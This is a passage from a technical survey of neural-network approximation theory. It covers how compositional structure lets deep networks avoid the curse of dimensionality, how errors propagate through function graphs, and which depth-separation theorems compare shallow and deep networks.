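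*Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal rate for this exchange when the activation function combines a triangular wave with an exponential piece. For Lipschitz functions and a fixed number of layers, the best average error is of order (W²B)^(−1/d), where W is the width and B the number of bits per weight. W²B is roughly the total number of bits in the network, so a narrower network with more precise weights can reach the same order of error as a wider one with less precise weights. Four hidden layers with at most 8d + 7 nonzero parameters are enough for any accuracy ε, but if the architecture stays fixed, the number of digits in the largest weights must grow like ε^(−d). ReLU networks of fixed depth can't make this exchange, because their error stays above a limit set by W even if the weights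 are unlimited.

The parameter count also depends on whether we include weights that are the same for every f. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, considered ReLU networks in which M adjustable numbers determine all P parameters through a fixed affine map. For Lipschitz functions, the best error is of order (P·M)^(−1/d) when M is at most P. Four adjustable numbers are therefore enough for any accuracy if P is large enough. The result assumes exact arithmetic, because one of these numbers may need a very large number of digits.

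Requiring stability only of the reconstruction, the map from parameters to functions, is enough to bring back the lower bound on the number of parameters N, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose that the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1 and that changing them by a distance δ changes the resulting function by at most γδ. For an error of order ε, we then need to know the parameters only to within about ε/γ, which takes roughly log₂(γ/ε) bits each. The total number of bits, N·log₂(γ/ε), must be at least of order ε^(−d/m), so if γ is fixed, N is at least of order ε^(−d/m)/log(1/ε).

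In a very deep network, γ can grow exponentially with N, so log₂ γ is of order N. The condition then becomes a bound on N², which explains the halved exponent. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2021), in *Lipschitz widths*, introduced a measure of the best possible error under this kind of requirement. They proved that when γ grows exponentially with N, an error of order N^(−2m/d) is the best possible for classes whose bit count is of order ε^(−d/m). *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) points out that the requirement doesn't restrict how the method selects the parameters, so it also applies when the selection is discontinuous.

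The number of bits needed depends only on the class, so changing the approximator can't remove the exponential growth. The smoothness class contains too many functions, and we have to restrict it to get by with fewer numbers. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) shows how much a bound based on smoothness alone can overestimate the network size needed, using the problem of finding the shortest distances between all pairs of v towns from a table of v² road lengths. The solution is a Lipschitz function of the road lengths, and the general bound for Lipschitz functions leads to networks of size ε^(−C·v²) for some constant C. But a standard algorithm solves the problem in v³ steps. Each step compares a known distance a with a detour of length b + c through a third town and keeps the smaller, which a network can compute exactly as a − ReLU(a − b − c). For 20 towns, the function has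 400 inputs, but the algorithm computes it in 8,000 steps that each take only three numbers.

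## How does composition replace the number of inputs by the size of the largest part?

The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)⋯(1 + x_d) has 2^d terms when multiplied out, because each variable is either in a term or not. Evaluating the factored form takes only d additions and d − 1 multiplications. With 20 variables, the expanded form has 1,048,576 terms, while the factored form needs 19 multiplications. With 100 variables, the counts are about 10^30 terms and 99 multiplications.

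The factored form takes few operations because it reuses intermediate results. The product of the first ten factors equals a sum of 1,024 terms, and so does the product of the last ten. Multiplying these two numbers accounts for all 1,048,576 terms at once. Poggio and colleagues give a more extreme example, the 1,024th power of a polynomial in two variables that has nine terms and degree 2 in each variable. Multiplied out, it can have 2,049² monomials, or about 4.2 million. A network with a smooth activation function can approximate it as closely as we like with 39 neurons, nine for the inner polynomial and three for each of ten squarings.

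A basis expansion can't reuse results in this way because it only adds up weighted functions. Kang and Gong (2020), in *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems*, point out that the Fourier coefficients of a sum can be found by adding the coefficients of its parts term by term, but those of f(g(x)) can't be found term by term from the coefficients of f and g. For example, sin(10·sin(2πx)) combines only two sine functions, but its Fourier series has infinitely many terms.

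Reuse also works when the steps of a calculation aren't multiplications. If each step takes only a few numbers, a deep network can approximate each one separately. The exponent in N then depends on the number of inputs to a step instead of d, although steep steps can magnify errors and bring back the exponential growth.

### Functions on a graph

Poggio and colleagues describe such a calculation by a function graph. It has d nodes that supply the variables. Every other node is a constituent function, which takes the values on its incoming edges and passes on its result. One last node returns the value of f. A balanced binary tree with eight variables gives

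f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))),

which has seven constituents with two inputs each, so k = 2. The product of the factors 1 + x_i has this form, with h₁ to h₄ equal to (1 + a)(1 + b) and the other three equal to ab.

The same function can have several graphs. Kang and Gong draw three for sin(x₁x₂) + cos(x₂x₃) + x₁x₃. Even a fixed graph doesn't determine the constituents, since we can double h₁ and let h₅ halve its first input without changing the function. *Deep vs. shallow networks* (2016) therefore treats a function on a graph as the list of its constituents. Every function of d variables also has a trivial graph with one constituent of d inputs, so a graph only helps if its constituents each have few inputs.

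Linear parts can have many inputs without making a function harder to approximate, because a network computes weighted sums exactly. Kang and Gong give the example of a power grid with 20 generators. The electrical torque on one generator depends on the rotor angles of all 20, but the formula only adds up 19 sines and 19 cosines of differences between two angles, so each nonlinear part has a single input.

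### The parameter count

Suppose constituent v has k_v inputs and bounded derivatives up to order m_v. Poggio and colleagues state that a deep network with the same graph reaches an error of ε with N of order

Σ_v ε^(−k_v/m_v),

where the sum runs over all constituents. For a binary tree whose parts all have smoothness m, this is (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m). By the chain rule, f itself also has m bounded derivatives, so without the graph we could only use the general bound ε^(−d/m). The number of variables has moved from the exponent to a factor in front. The theorem assumes an infinitely differentiable activation function that isn't a polynomial, but ReLU networks have similar bounds.

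The result doesn't contradict the lower bounds for smoothness classes, because compositional functions make up a much smaller class. Those bounds came from functions with an independent bump in each of s^d cells. With s = 10 and eight variables, there are 10^8 bump heights to choose. If f is instead composed of seven functions of two variables, each with 10^2 cells, there are only 700 heights to choose, because the seven functions determine f.

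The exponent 2/m can't be improved if the parameters depend continuously on f. Up to a constant factor, the class contains every function of x₁ and x₂ with smoothness m, since h₁ can be any such function while h₅ and h₇ return its value unchanged. Approximating these functions takes on the order of ε^(−2/m) parameters.

### How errors pass up the tree

To prove the bound for the tree, we replace each constituent with a small network that approximates it to within δ. Each small network has two inputs, so it needs on the order of δ^(−2/m) parameters, by the bound for smoothness classes with d = 2. We then connect the small networks in the same way as the constituents.

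The upper networks receive slightly wrong inputs, so we need to know how much an error grows on its way up. Let B be a Lipschitz constant for the constituents, so that the result of h changes by at most B times the largest change in any of its inputs. Suppose h should receive a and b but its replacement P receives a′ and b′, each off by at most e. Adding and subtracting h(a′, b′) gives

|h(a, b) − P(a′, b′)| ≤ |h(a, b) − h(a′, b′)| + |h(a′, b′) − P(a′, b′)| ≤ B·e + δ.

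The constituents at the bottom receive exact inputs, so their error is at most δ. One level up it is at most δ + Bδ, and after L levels it is at most

(1 + B + B² + … + B^(L−1))·δ.

We choose δ so that this equals ε, then add up the sizes of the small networks to get the total N. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, call this step "good propagation of errors" and use it to turn theorems about shallow networks into theorems about deep ones.

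The error must be measured in the maximum norm. If h₁ and h₂ barely vary, all the inputs that h₅ receives lie in a tiny patch of the square, and a network that approximates h₅ well on average could still be badly wrong there. The approximate inputs must also stay inside the region where P is accurate. If the true values lie between 0 and 1, two extra neurons can ensure this by computing ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), which leaves values in that range unchanged and moves the others to the nearer endpoint. This never increases the error, because the true values are already in the range.

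### Eight variables in numbers

For the eight-variable tree with m = 2, ε = 0.01 and all constants in the bounds set to 1, each constituent needs δ^(−1) parameters. If we ignore the growth of errors and set δ = 0.01, the network needs 7 × 100 = 700 parameters. The general bound for functions of eight variables gives 0.01^(−4) = 10^8 parameters.

The 700 is too low, because the errors of all three levels add up. For B = 1 the total error is 3δ, so δ must be 0.01/3, and the count rises to 7 × 300 = 2,100. For B = 2 the total error is (1 + 2 + 4)δ = 7δ, so δ must be 0.01/7, and the count rises to 7 × 700 = 4,900.

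Both values of B are realistic. Poggio and colleagues require that the maxima of each constituent and all its derivatives add up to at most 1, which implies B ≤ 1. If each slope can separately be as large as 1, changing both inputs at once can change the result twice as much, so B is 2. Multiplication is an example, because changing a and b by e each when they are near 1 changes ab by up to 2e. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for the product of d variables. Each level doubles the error and adds a new δ, so the total error is (d − 1)·δ when d is a power of 2.

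### Balanced trees and long chains

Summaries of the theorem often leave out the condition on B. For example, the informal version in *Position* (2025) gives a count of order d·ε^(−2) with no Lipschitz constant. Bachmayr, Nouy and Schneider (2021), in *Approximation by tree tensor networks in high dimensions*, point out that the original theorem assumed B ≤ 1 and so didn't mention how the complexity depends on the number of levels L. For larger B, the complexity contains the factor B^L.

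What this factor does depends on the shape of the tree. A balanced binary tree has L = log₂ d levels, so B^L = d^(log₂ B), which is only a power of d. For B = 2 it is d, and for B = 4 it is d². At the other extreme is a chain, which takes in one new variable at a time:

f = h_(d−1)(… h₂(h₁(x₁, x₂), x₃) …, x_d).

A chain that adds one variable at a time has d − 1 levels, so B^L grows exponentially with d if B is above 1. Each new variable is exact, so only the running result carries an error, and B need only bound each function's slope with respect to that result.

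The following counts again use m = 2, ε = 0.01 and constants of 1:

| Variables d | Balanced tree, B = 1 | Balanced tree, B = 2, or chain, B = 1 | Chain, B = 2 | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,100 | 4,900 | 88,900 | 10^8 |
| 64 | 37,800 | 396,900 | about 6 × 10^22 | 10^64 |
| 1,024 | 1,023,000 | about 10^8 | about 9 × 10^312 | 10^1024 |

We could save some parameters in the chain by approximating the early parts more accurately than the late ones, because errors in the early parts grow the most. For eight variables and B = 2, the best choice of accuracies reduces the parameter count from 88,900 to about 62,000, but the count still roughly doubles with every additional variable.

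Errors can grow this fast. The hat with its peak at 1/2 has slope 2 or −2. Applying it seven times takes 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.301 to 0.528, so the initial difference of 0.001 doubles seven times, to 0.128.

However, a bound based on the steepest part can be far too pessimistic. For a chain of L functions with Lipschitz constants B₁, …, B_L, Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, multiplies each part's error by the constants of all later parts and adds the results. If each part's error is at most δ and the largest constant B is at least 1, this sum is at most L·B^(L−1)·δ. But if the parts alternately double and halve the running value, no error ever grows by more than a factor of 2, while B^(L−1) is 2^(L−1). Kang and Gong's version covers any graph. It multiplies each part's error by a Lipschitz constant that measures how strongly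 the final output responds to that part's result, and adds the products.

A long chain is also harmless if each step changes the value only a little. Kang and Gong treat numerical methods for differential equations as compositions in which each step replaces x by x + h·g(x) for a small step size h. If g has Lipschitz constant 1, each step has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + h. Over 1,000 steps with h = 0.001, an early error grows by a factor of at most 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. Approximating g to within η adds an error of at most hη per step, and the final error is at most about 1.72η.

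Errors can also accumulate when a graph uses the same result several times, because the error in that result reaches the output along several paths. If each constituent takes the two previous results and has a slope of only 1 in each, the error bounds grow like Fibonacci numbers and reach 17,710δ after 20 constituents.

Parts that aren't Lipschitz can amplify small errors more. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, where it turns an error of δ into √δ. Two square roots in a row turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.1. Huang and colleagues account for this by multiplying a part's smoothness by the Hölder exponents of the rough parts above it. Below two square roots, a part with m = 2 is treated as if it had m = 1/2, so the exponent in its parameter count rises from k/2 to 2k.

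### Sums of small functions

Many statistical models add up functions of a few variables each. In *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Tang (2025) writes such a sum as a graph that computes the small functions and then adds them one at a time. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, so f can be a sum of 190 two-variable functions. The network does the additions exactly, but the errors in the 190 functions add up, so each function must be approximated to within ε/190. With m = 2, ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, this takes 190 × 19,000, or about 3.6 million, parameters, compared with 10^20 from the general bound.

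### Keeping the roughness in parts with few inputs

Composition can help even when d is small. Poggio and colleagues use the example |x² − y²|, which has a crease where x = y. As a function of two variables it is only Lipschitz, so the general bound gives ε^(−2), or 10,000 parameters for ε = 0.01. But it is also the composition of the polynomial x² − y² and the absolute value |t|. The polynomial is smooth, and |t| has a crease but takes only one input, so the number of parameters falls to order ε^(−1), or about 100.

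A ReLU network does better still. The absolute value is exactly ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). For inputs between 0 and 1, three sawtooth steps approximate each square to within 1/256. Neither approximation is ever below the true square, so their difference is also off by at most 1/256. Each square takes six neurons and the absolute value takes two, for a total of 14.

The general bound depends on all d inputs and on the smoothness of the roughest part. In the bound for compositions, each constituent has its own ratio k_v/m_v, and the largest ratio determines the exponent. At ε = 0.01, a five-input part with m = 10 has ratio 1/2 and needs about 10 parameters, while a one-input part with m = 1 has ratio 1 and needs about 100. A rough function of many variables can therefore need few parameters if its roughness comes from parts with few inputs. For example, the function |x₁x₂x₃x₄ − x₅x₆x₇x₈| is only Lipschitz,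 so the general bound for eight variables gives 10^16 parameters at ε = 0.01. As a composition, it consists of a few multiplications, a subtraction and an absolute value, and only the absolute value, which has one input, is rough.

### Tree tensor networks can use the structure too

Bachmayr and colleagues prove that tree tensor networks, which combine lists of r numbers along a tree, also approximate these functions without the curse. The ranks stay small because f depends on the variables in each branch only through one number t, the result of that branch. Approximating this dependence with r functions of t gives an error of order r^(−m), so f is close to a sum of r products, each with one factor for the branch and one for the other variables. The rank needed for error ε is therefore of order ε^(−1/m), however many variables the branch contains.

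Each node of the tree connects three lists of this length, so it needs r³ numbers. The total grows like ε^(−3/m), compared with ε^(−2/m) for the neural network. With m = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000 numbers per constituent instead of 100. Bachmayr and colleagues obtain this rate for any m when they measure the error in mean square, and for m up to 2 in the maximum norm. Their bound contains a factor of B^(3L), so long chains of steep parts are a problem here too. But tensor networks are much easier to handle numerically than neural networks.

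### Why the network's graph can be larger

Poggio and colleagues note that the network's graph only needs to contain the function's graph, because the weights on the extra connections can be zero. One network can therefore be used for many functions whose graphs fit inside it. The drawback is that the resources required depend on all the network's parameters, not just those the function needs.

How much this increases the count depends on how we build the network. If four parts, each w neurons wide, sit side by side in a fully connected network, there are 16w² weights between consecutive layers, and 12w² of them, those linking different parts, have to be zero. For d variables, the bottom level of the tree has d/2 parts, so full connection multiplies its weights by d/2, which is a large increase but not an exponential one.

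A more serious problem is that the usual construction for a single part is shallow and wide, with about δ^(−k/m) neurons in a layer, and fully connecting two layers of that width would take about the square of that number of weights. Tang avoids this by splitting the inputs of a part into two halves. The network computes one list of bumps for each half, and the weight matrix between two layers holds the coefficients for all products of a bump from one list with a bump from the other. For a part with two inputs, m = 2 and δ = 0.01, each list has about ten bumps, and the matrix holds the 100 coefficients.

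With this construction, Tang shows that fully connected ReLU networks approximate functions on a graph with order ε^(−k/m)·(log(1/ε) + 1) weights, where k is the largest number of inputs to any part. The constant depends on k, m and the number of nodes in the graph. It can grow with d because the input variables count as nodes, and it also includes any growth of errors along the graph.

In convolutional networks, parts at the same level share their weights. For the eight-variable tree, sharing reduces seven sets of weights to three, and for d variables it replaces the factor d − 1 with log₂ d. The exponent stays the same, so Poggio and colleagues attribute the exponential advantage of these networks to each part having few inputs, not to weight sharing.

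### Bounding the weights instead of counting them

Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, and a limit on the number of parameters doesn't describe them well. Huang and colleagues limit the size of the weights instead. For each hidden layer, they add 1 to the sum of the squares of the layer's weights and biases and take the square root. For the output layer, they take the square root of the sum of its squared weights. κ is the product of these numbers over all layers. The network can be any width as long as κ stays within a given limit.

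Increasing the width can reduce the error without using up this budget. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues average w ramps of the form 2·ReLU(x − b), with the bends b evenly spaced. The error is at most 1/(2w²), and κ never exceeds 3, because the output weights shrink like 1/w as the network gets wider.

For a single function of d variables with smoothness m, they obtain an error of order

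κ^(−2m/(2 + d(D + 1))),

where D = 2⌈log₂(d + m − 1)⌉ + 2 is the number of hidden layers. For a composition with L levels, whose parts are at least Lipschitz and have at most k inputs, the error is of order

κ^(−2m/(2L + k(D + L))),

with D = 2L⌈log₂(k + m − 1)⌉ + 2L. Here k takes the place of d, but the number of levels now enters the exponent. Feeding one network into another roughly multiplies their values of κ. With L levels, each level can therefore use only about the L-th root of the budget.

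For a balanced binary tree with m = 2, the error falls like κ^(−1/(4 log₂ d)). With ε = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the required κ compares with that for a general smooth function as follows:

| Variables d | Binary tree | General smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^24 | 10^45 |
| 64 | 10^48 | 10^545 |

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because κ is a product over many layers. The network for the eight-variable tree has 19 weight matrices, and each contributes a factor of about 18 on average.

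For a fixed error ε, the required κ grows as a power of d, but the exponent is 4·log₂(1/ε), which is about 27 at ε = 0.01 and rises as ε shrinks. In the parameter count for the same tree, by contrast, the exponent of 1/ε is 2/m for every d. The constant that Huang and colleagues leave out also grows with d, but only as a power of d. If the number of levels stays fixed as d grows, the exponent of 1/ε in κ no longer depends on d. Huang and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so the dependence on the number of levels may come from their construction and not from the problem.

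## Is depth necessary to use the structure?

For a function built on a binary tree, a deep network needs on the order of (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m) parameters, while the count for shallow networks is of order ε^(−d/m). These counts don't prove that shallow networks can't use compositional structure. Proving that requires finding a compositional function and showing that no small shallow network approximates it. Such proofs exist, but each depends on how we measure the error and where the inputs lie. Shallow networks also approximate one large class of functions well in any number of variables.

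### A bound for the class is not a bound for its members

The lower bound of order ε^(−d/m) for the smoothness class comes from functions with an independent bump in each of s^d cells. These functions aren't compositions of functions with few inputs. A compositional function in the same class may need far fewer parameters.

Poggio and colleagues describe shallow networks as "blind" to compositional structure. These networks have no known general way to use it, so the best general guarantee is that on the order of ε^(−d/m) neurons are enough. In the preprint of their 2017 paper, the exponential lower bound for compositional functions depends on an assumption introduced with the words "It seems natural to assume". The assumption is false for some compositions. For example, if f is a sum of 190 functions of two variables each, a shallow network can approximate each function with its own group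 of neurons and add up the groups in the output, so it needs about as many neurons as a deep network.

The preprint and journal versions of *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* also include a lower bound for a class of compositional functions (Theorem 5). Under this bound, the worst error of a shallow network never falls below a fixed constant, however many neurons it has. That can't hold for functions with uniformly bounded derivatives, because the upper bound for shallow networks makes their error shrink to zero. The proof uses a bump on a ball of radius 4^(−N) but mistakenly treats its integral as if it didn't shrink with N, so the evidence that depth matters has to come from other results.

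### Counting oscillations

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gave a short proof for the sawtooth H_j, which is the hat function applied j times. A ReLU network with j hidden layers of two neurons each computes H_j exactly. H_j has 2^(j−1) teeth, so it rises or falls 2^j times between 0 and 1.

A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function, which can't have many pieces unless the network is deep or very wide. A sum of piecewise linear functions has at most as many pieces as its terms combined, because it bends only where one of them does. Applying ReLU at most doubles the number of pieces, since each piece can cross zero only once. A neuron in the first layer has at most two pieces, so a weighted sum of W of them has at most 2W. Each further layer multiplies the number by at most 2W, so a network with L hidden layers of width W has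 at most (2W)^L pieces.

Suppose such a network differs from H_j by less than 1/2 everywhere. Its output is then below 1/2 wherever H_j is 0 and above 1/2 wherever H_j is 1, so it crosses the height 1/2 at least 2^j times. One straight piece can cross it only once, so (2W)^L must be at least 2^j. For j = 20, that gives these widths:

| Hidden layers L | Width W must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 |
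| 2 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 |

The shallow network still does poorly when the error is measured as an average. Telgarsky labels 2^j evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1 and counts how many of them a network puts on the wrong side of 1/2. For j = 20, a shallow network with 1,000 neurons gets about a third of the million points wrong.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to any number of variables and to many other kinds of neurons. For every j, there is a ReLU network with 2j³ + 8 layers and 3j³ + 12 neurons that any network with at most j layers and 2^j neurons approximates with an average absolute error of at least 1/64 over the unit cube. For j = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, while a network of 20 layers needs more than a million to get a smaller error. For j = 10, the theorem shows no saving, because the deep network has 3,012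 neurons and the shallower networks are only shown to need more than 1,024. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a sharper version, in which the deep network needs only on the order of j² layers and neurons.

In these results, the shallower network's weights can be arbitrarily large and the inputs are uniformly distributed. But H_j has slopes of ±2^j. Scaled to have Lipschitz constant 1, it has teeth only 2^(−j) high, so for j = 20 the zero function approximates it to within a millionth. The sawtooth therefore shows that depth can produce many oscillations with few units, but not that shallow networks suffer from the curse of dimensionality, because the proof needs only one variable.

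Depth also gives little control over which oscillations a network produces. Telgarsky proved that a network with a fixed graph, p parameters and l layers misclassifies at least a quarter of the points for most random labellings, once there are somewhat more than p·l² points.

### A function of the distance from the origin

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compared networks with one and two hidden layers for approximating functions of d variables. Their target function is approximately radial, so it depends almost only on the distance of x from the origin. It composes one-variable functions by squaring each variable, adding the squares, and applying one more function to the sum. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with on the order of d^(19/4) neurons. A network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at least a constant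 c unless its number of neurons grows exponentially with d.

The proof breaks a function into waves, each with a frequency vector that points in the direction in which the wave varies. A neuron in a shallow network varies only in the direction of its weight vector, so all of its frequency vectors lie on one line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir measure the error under a probability density chosen to thicken each line into a tube of fixed radius, so all the frequencies of a shallow network with N neurons lie inside N tubes.

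Far from the origin, N tubes cover only a fraction of about N·e^(−d) of a sphere's surface. A radial function's Fourier mass is spread evenly over each such sphere. If the function has enough mass far from the origin, nearly all of that mass lies outside the tubes unless N is exponentially large in d, and the mass outside the tubes contributes directly to the squared error.

This argument works for any weights and almost any activation function, even a different one for each neuron, but it depends on the density, which has heavy tails and doesn't occur in practice. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues for inputs that are instead uniform on the cube from −1 to 1. For any fixed mean squared error, the width a shallow network needs to approximate a Lipschitz function then grows only polynomially in d, though the power may depend on the error.

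A more recent separation, by Safran and colleagues, does not use such an unusual distribution. The inputs lie in the unit ball, and neither the Lipschitz constant of the target nor the error depends on d. The proof requires a bound on the shallow network's weights, but that bound can be exponential in d.

### The product of d variables

The product x₁x₂⋯x_d is a composition of two-input multiplications along a binary tree. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, counted the neurons needed to approximate it as closely as we like with a smooth activation function σ. A deep network needs at most 4d, since four neurons multiply two numbers. For small x and y,

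σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(y − x) ≈ 4σ″(0)·xy.

A shallow network needs exactly 2^d neurons to multiply d variables, if it has no biases and the Taylor coefficients of its activation function σ up to order 2d are all nonzero. For 20 variables, that is 1,048,576 neurons, while a deep network can do it with 80.

A short calculation shows that the shallow count grows exponentially in d even when the network has biases. Let d be even, and let S and T be two sets of d/2 variables. Differentiating the product once in each variable in S and then once in each variable in T gives 1 if S and T have no variable in common. Otherwise it gives 0, because the product is linear in every variable. A table of these values, with a row for each S and a column for each T, has exactly one 1 in every row and column, so its rank is C(d, d/2).

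For a single neuron, the same derivative at a fixed point is a constant times the weights of the variables in S times the weights of those in T. Its table therefore has rank 1, and the table for N neurons has rank at most N. So N must be at least C(d, d/2), or 184,756 for 20 variables. Coming arbitrarily close with fewer neurons is impossible too, because tables of rank at most N can't approach a table of higher rank. (If we first average both functions over a small neighbourhood, their derivatives are close whenever the functions are.)

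Most of the saving comes from the second hidden layer. With two hidden layers, we can split 64 variables into eight groups of eight, multiply each group with 2^8 neurons, and multiply the eight results with another 2^8. Rolnick and Tegmark's construction gives these totals for 64 variables:

| Hidden layers | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 2 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 336 |
| 6 | 252 |

They conjecture that no network with the same number of layers can do much better.

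The exponential count applies when the number of neurons stays fixed while the maximum error goes to zero and the weights can grow without limit. It doesn't determine how many neurons a fixed error requires. That question is trivial for mean-square error with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], because the squared product averages 3^(−d), so the zero function is a good approximation.

Poggio and colleagues also support the exponential count with Johan Håstad's theorem on parity, the product of d numbers that are each 1 or −1. Håstad proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to compute parity. But Eldan and Shamir point out that a single hidden layer of about d neurons can compute it, because neurons can add and parity depends only on how many of the numbers are −1.

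### One more layer at every depth

For a decade, nobody could prove an exponential gap in width between two fixed depths when the shallower network already had two hidden layers. In August 2026, Safran proved one for every number L of hidden layers in the shallower network. The target is a function of d variables that takes values from 0 to 1 and is Lipschitz with constant 1. A network with L + 1 hidden layers and width of order d⁴ computes it exactly. Any network with L hidden layers has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 if its width is at most 2^d/(2dL). For L = 1, this width limit exceeds d⁴, the deeper network's width up to a constant factor, once d reaches 24.

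The proof removes one layer at a time. It starts with a function that is hard for networks with L − 1 hidden layers and places a tiny copy of it at each of the 2^d corners of a cube, shifted slightly so that no hyperplane cuts more than d copies. Each neuron in the first layer changes slope only across one hyperplane, so W neurons change slope inside at most W·d copies. On every other copy the first layer is linear and can be merged into the second, which leaves a network with L − 1 hidden layers that must approximate the original hard function. The deeper network uses its extra layer to fold all the copies onto one another.

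To make the target Lipschitz with constant 1, Safran has to enlarge the copies until the inputs lie at a distance of 2^(L·d³) from the origin, up to a constant in the exponent. Shrinking the inputs back to the unit cube would make the target exponentially steep, like the sawtooth. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed why such scales are hard to avoid. For inputs at moderate distances and targets of moderate steepness, proving a gap between networks with three or more hidden layers and deeper ones would solve long-open problems about threshold circuits, which are networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. No such obstacle is known for separating two hidden layers from three, but that case is also open.

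The conditions of the five separations differ as follows:

| Target | Error measure | Inputs | Weights of the shallower network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | Maximum or average | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Any size |
| Radial function | Mean square | One special heavy-tailed density | Any size |
| Product of d variables | Maximum, going to zero | Any fixed cube around the origin | Any size |
| Target on the unit ball | Mean square | Inside the unit ball | At most exponential in d |
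| Copies at the corners | Mean square | Cubes exponentially far from the origin | Any size |

Gaps between shallower and deeper networks are easier to prove if the network has to reproduce the target exactly. Safran constructs a function on the cube [−1, 1]^d, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d, that a network with three hidden layers of moderate width can compute. A network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in the first layer to do the same. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives functions of d binary inputs that a network of constant width and depth d + 1 computes exactly. If a network of depth L and width W also computes them exactly, W^L must be at least of order 2^d. For 100 inputs and ten layers, that is a width of about 1,000. But small threshold circuits of constant depth can compute the same outputs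 with an exponentially small rounding error, so this gap disappears if we allow that error.

### Functions that shallow networks approximate well

The strongest result in favour of shallow networks is older than all of these. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions that are sums or integrals of waves. Multiply the amplitude of each wave by the length of its frequency vector, add up the results, and call the total C. If C is finite and the inputs lie in a ball of radius r, some shallow network with N neurons has a mean squared error of at most

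(2rC)²/N,

for any distribution of the inputs in the ball. The root mean squared error is therefore of order N^(−1/2), whatever d is. For ε = 0.01 and rC = 1, 40,000 neurons are enough. Barron's neurons are sigmoidal, meaning that their output goes from 0 to 1, but ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is such a function, so twice as many ReLU neurons will do.

The proof resembles integration with random points. A function with finite C is an average over infinitely many sigmoidal neurons. If we draw N of them at random, the expected squared error of their average falls like 1/N, and at least one draw does as well as the expectation. Barron also showed that for any fixed set of N basis functions, some function in the class has a root mean squared error of at least order N^(−1/d). With constants set to 1 and d = 20, guaranteeing an error of ε = 0.01 with a fixed basis therefore takes at least 10^40 terms.

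However, C can itself depend on the number of variables. For example, the product cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂)⋯cos(πx_d) is the average of 2^d waves whose frequency vectors all have length π√d, so C = π√d. The unit cube fits in a ball of radius √d/2, which gives N = (πd/ε)² neurons. For 20 variables and ε = 0.01, that is about 39 million. This is large, but N grows only like d², so a shallow network avoids the curse here even though all the variables interact.

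Suppose each cosine is replaced by a slightly squarer wave, sin(πx) + sin(3πx)/3, scaled so that its maximum is 1. The amplitudes in each factor then add up to √2 instead of 1, so those of the product add up to 2^(d/2). C is at least 2^(d/2)·π√d, and Barron's bound on N grows by a factor of at least 2^d, or about a million for 20 variables. The two products have the same function graph and almost the same factors. Barron's bound is only an upper bound, so a smaller shallow network might exist for the second product.

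Barron notes that C is often exponentially large in d, typically for radial functions. The Gaussian is an exception, with C at most √d. The amplitudes have to fall faster as d grows because there are more high frequencies to add up. C is finite if f has continuous derivatives up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2, which is 12 for 20 variables and 394 for the 784 pixels of a small image. Even then C can be huge, since the bound on it involves exponentially many derivatives. An approximation that relies only on smoothness also requires m, the number of derivatives, to be about d/2 to reach an error of order N^(−1/2), but some functions with few derivatives have a finite C.

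For radial functions, Barron also suggests supplying the squares of the variables as extra inputs, which in effect computes the first layer of the composition by hand. A radial function then depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, and C no longer has to grow with d.

### The experiments of 2017

Poggio and colleagues tested their theory on a function of four variables, h₂(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)). They compared a shallow network with a tree-shaped one with the same number of parameters, training each on 60,000 examples. To come as close as possible to the best achievable approximation, they ran 200 random searches over training settings such as the step size and reported the run with the lowest training error. They did this for a ReLU target with ReLU networks and for a smooth target with a smooth activation function, and they present the results as support for the theorems.

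This test used only four variables, so it provides little evidence about exponential growth in d. The ReLU target also had a single ReLU at each node of the tree, so a tree-shaped ReLU network could represent it exactly.

Their other experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained two convolutional networks with four convolutional layers and a final classification layer. One used the same filter weights at every position in the image, and the other used separate weights at each position. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks of two and five layers, with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained all the networks for 60 passes through the data.

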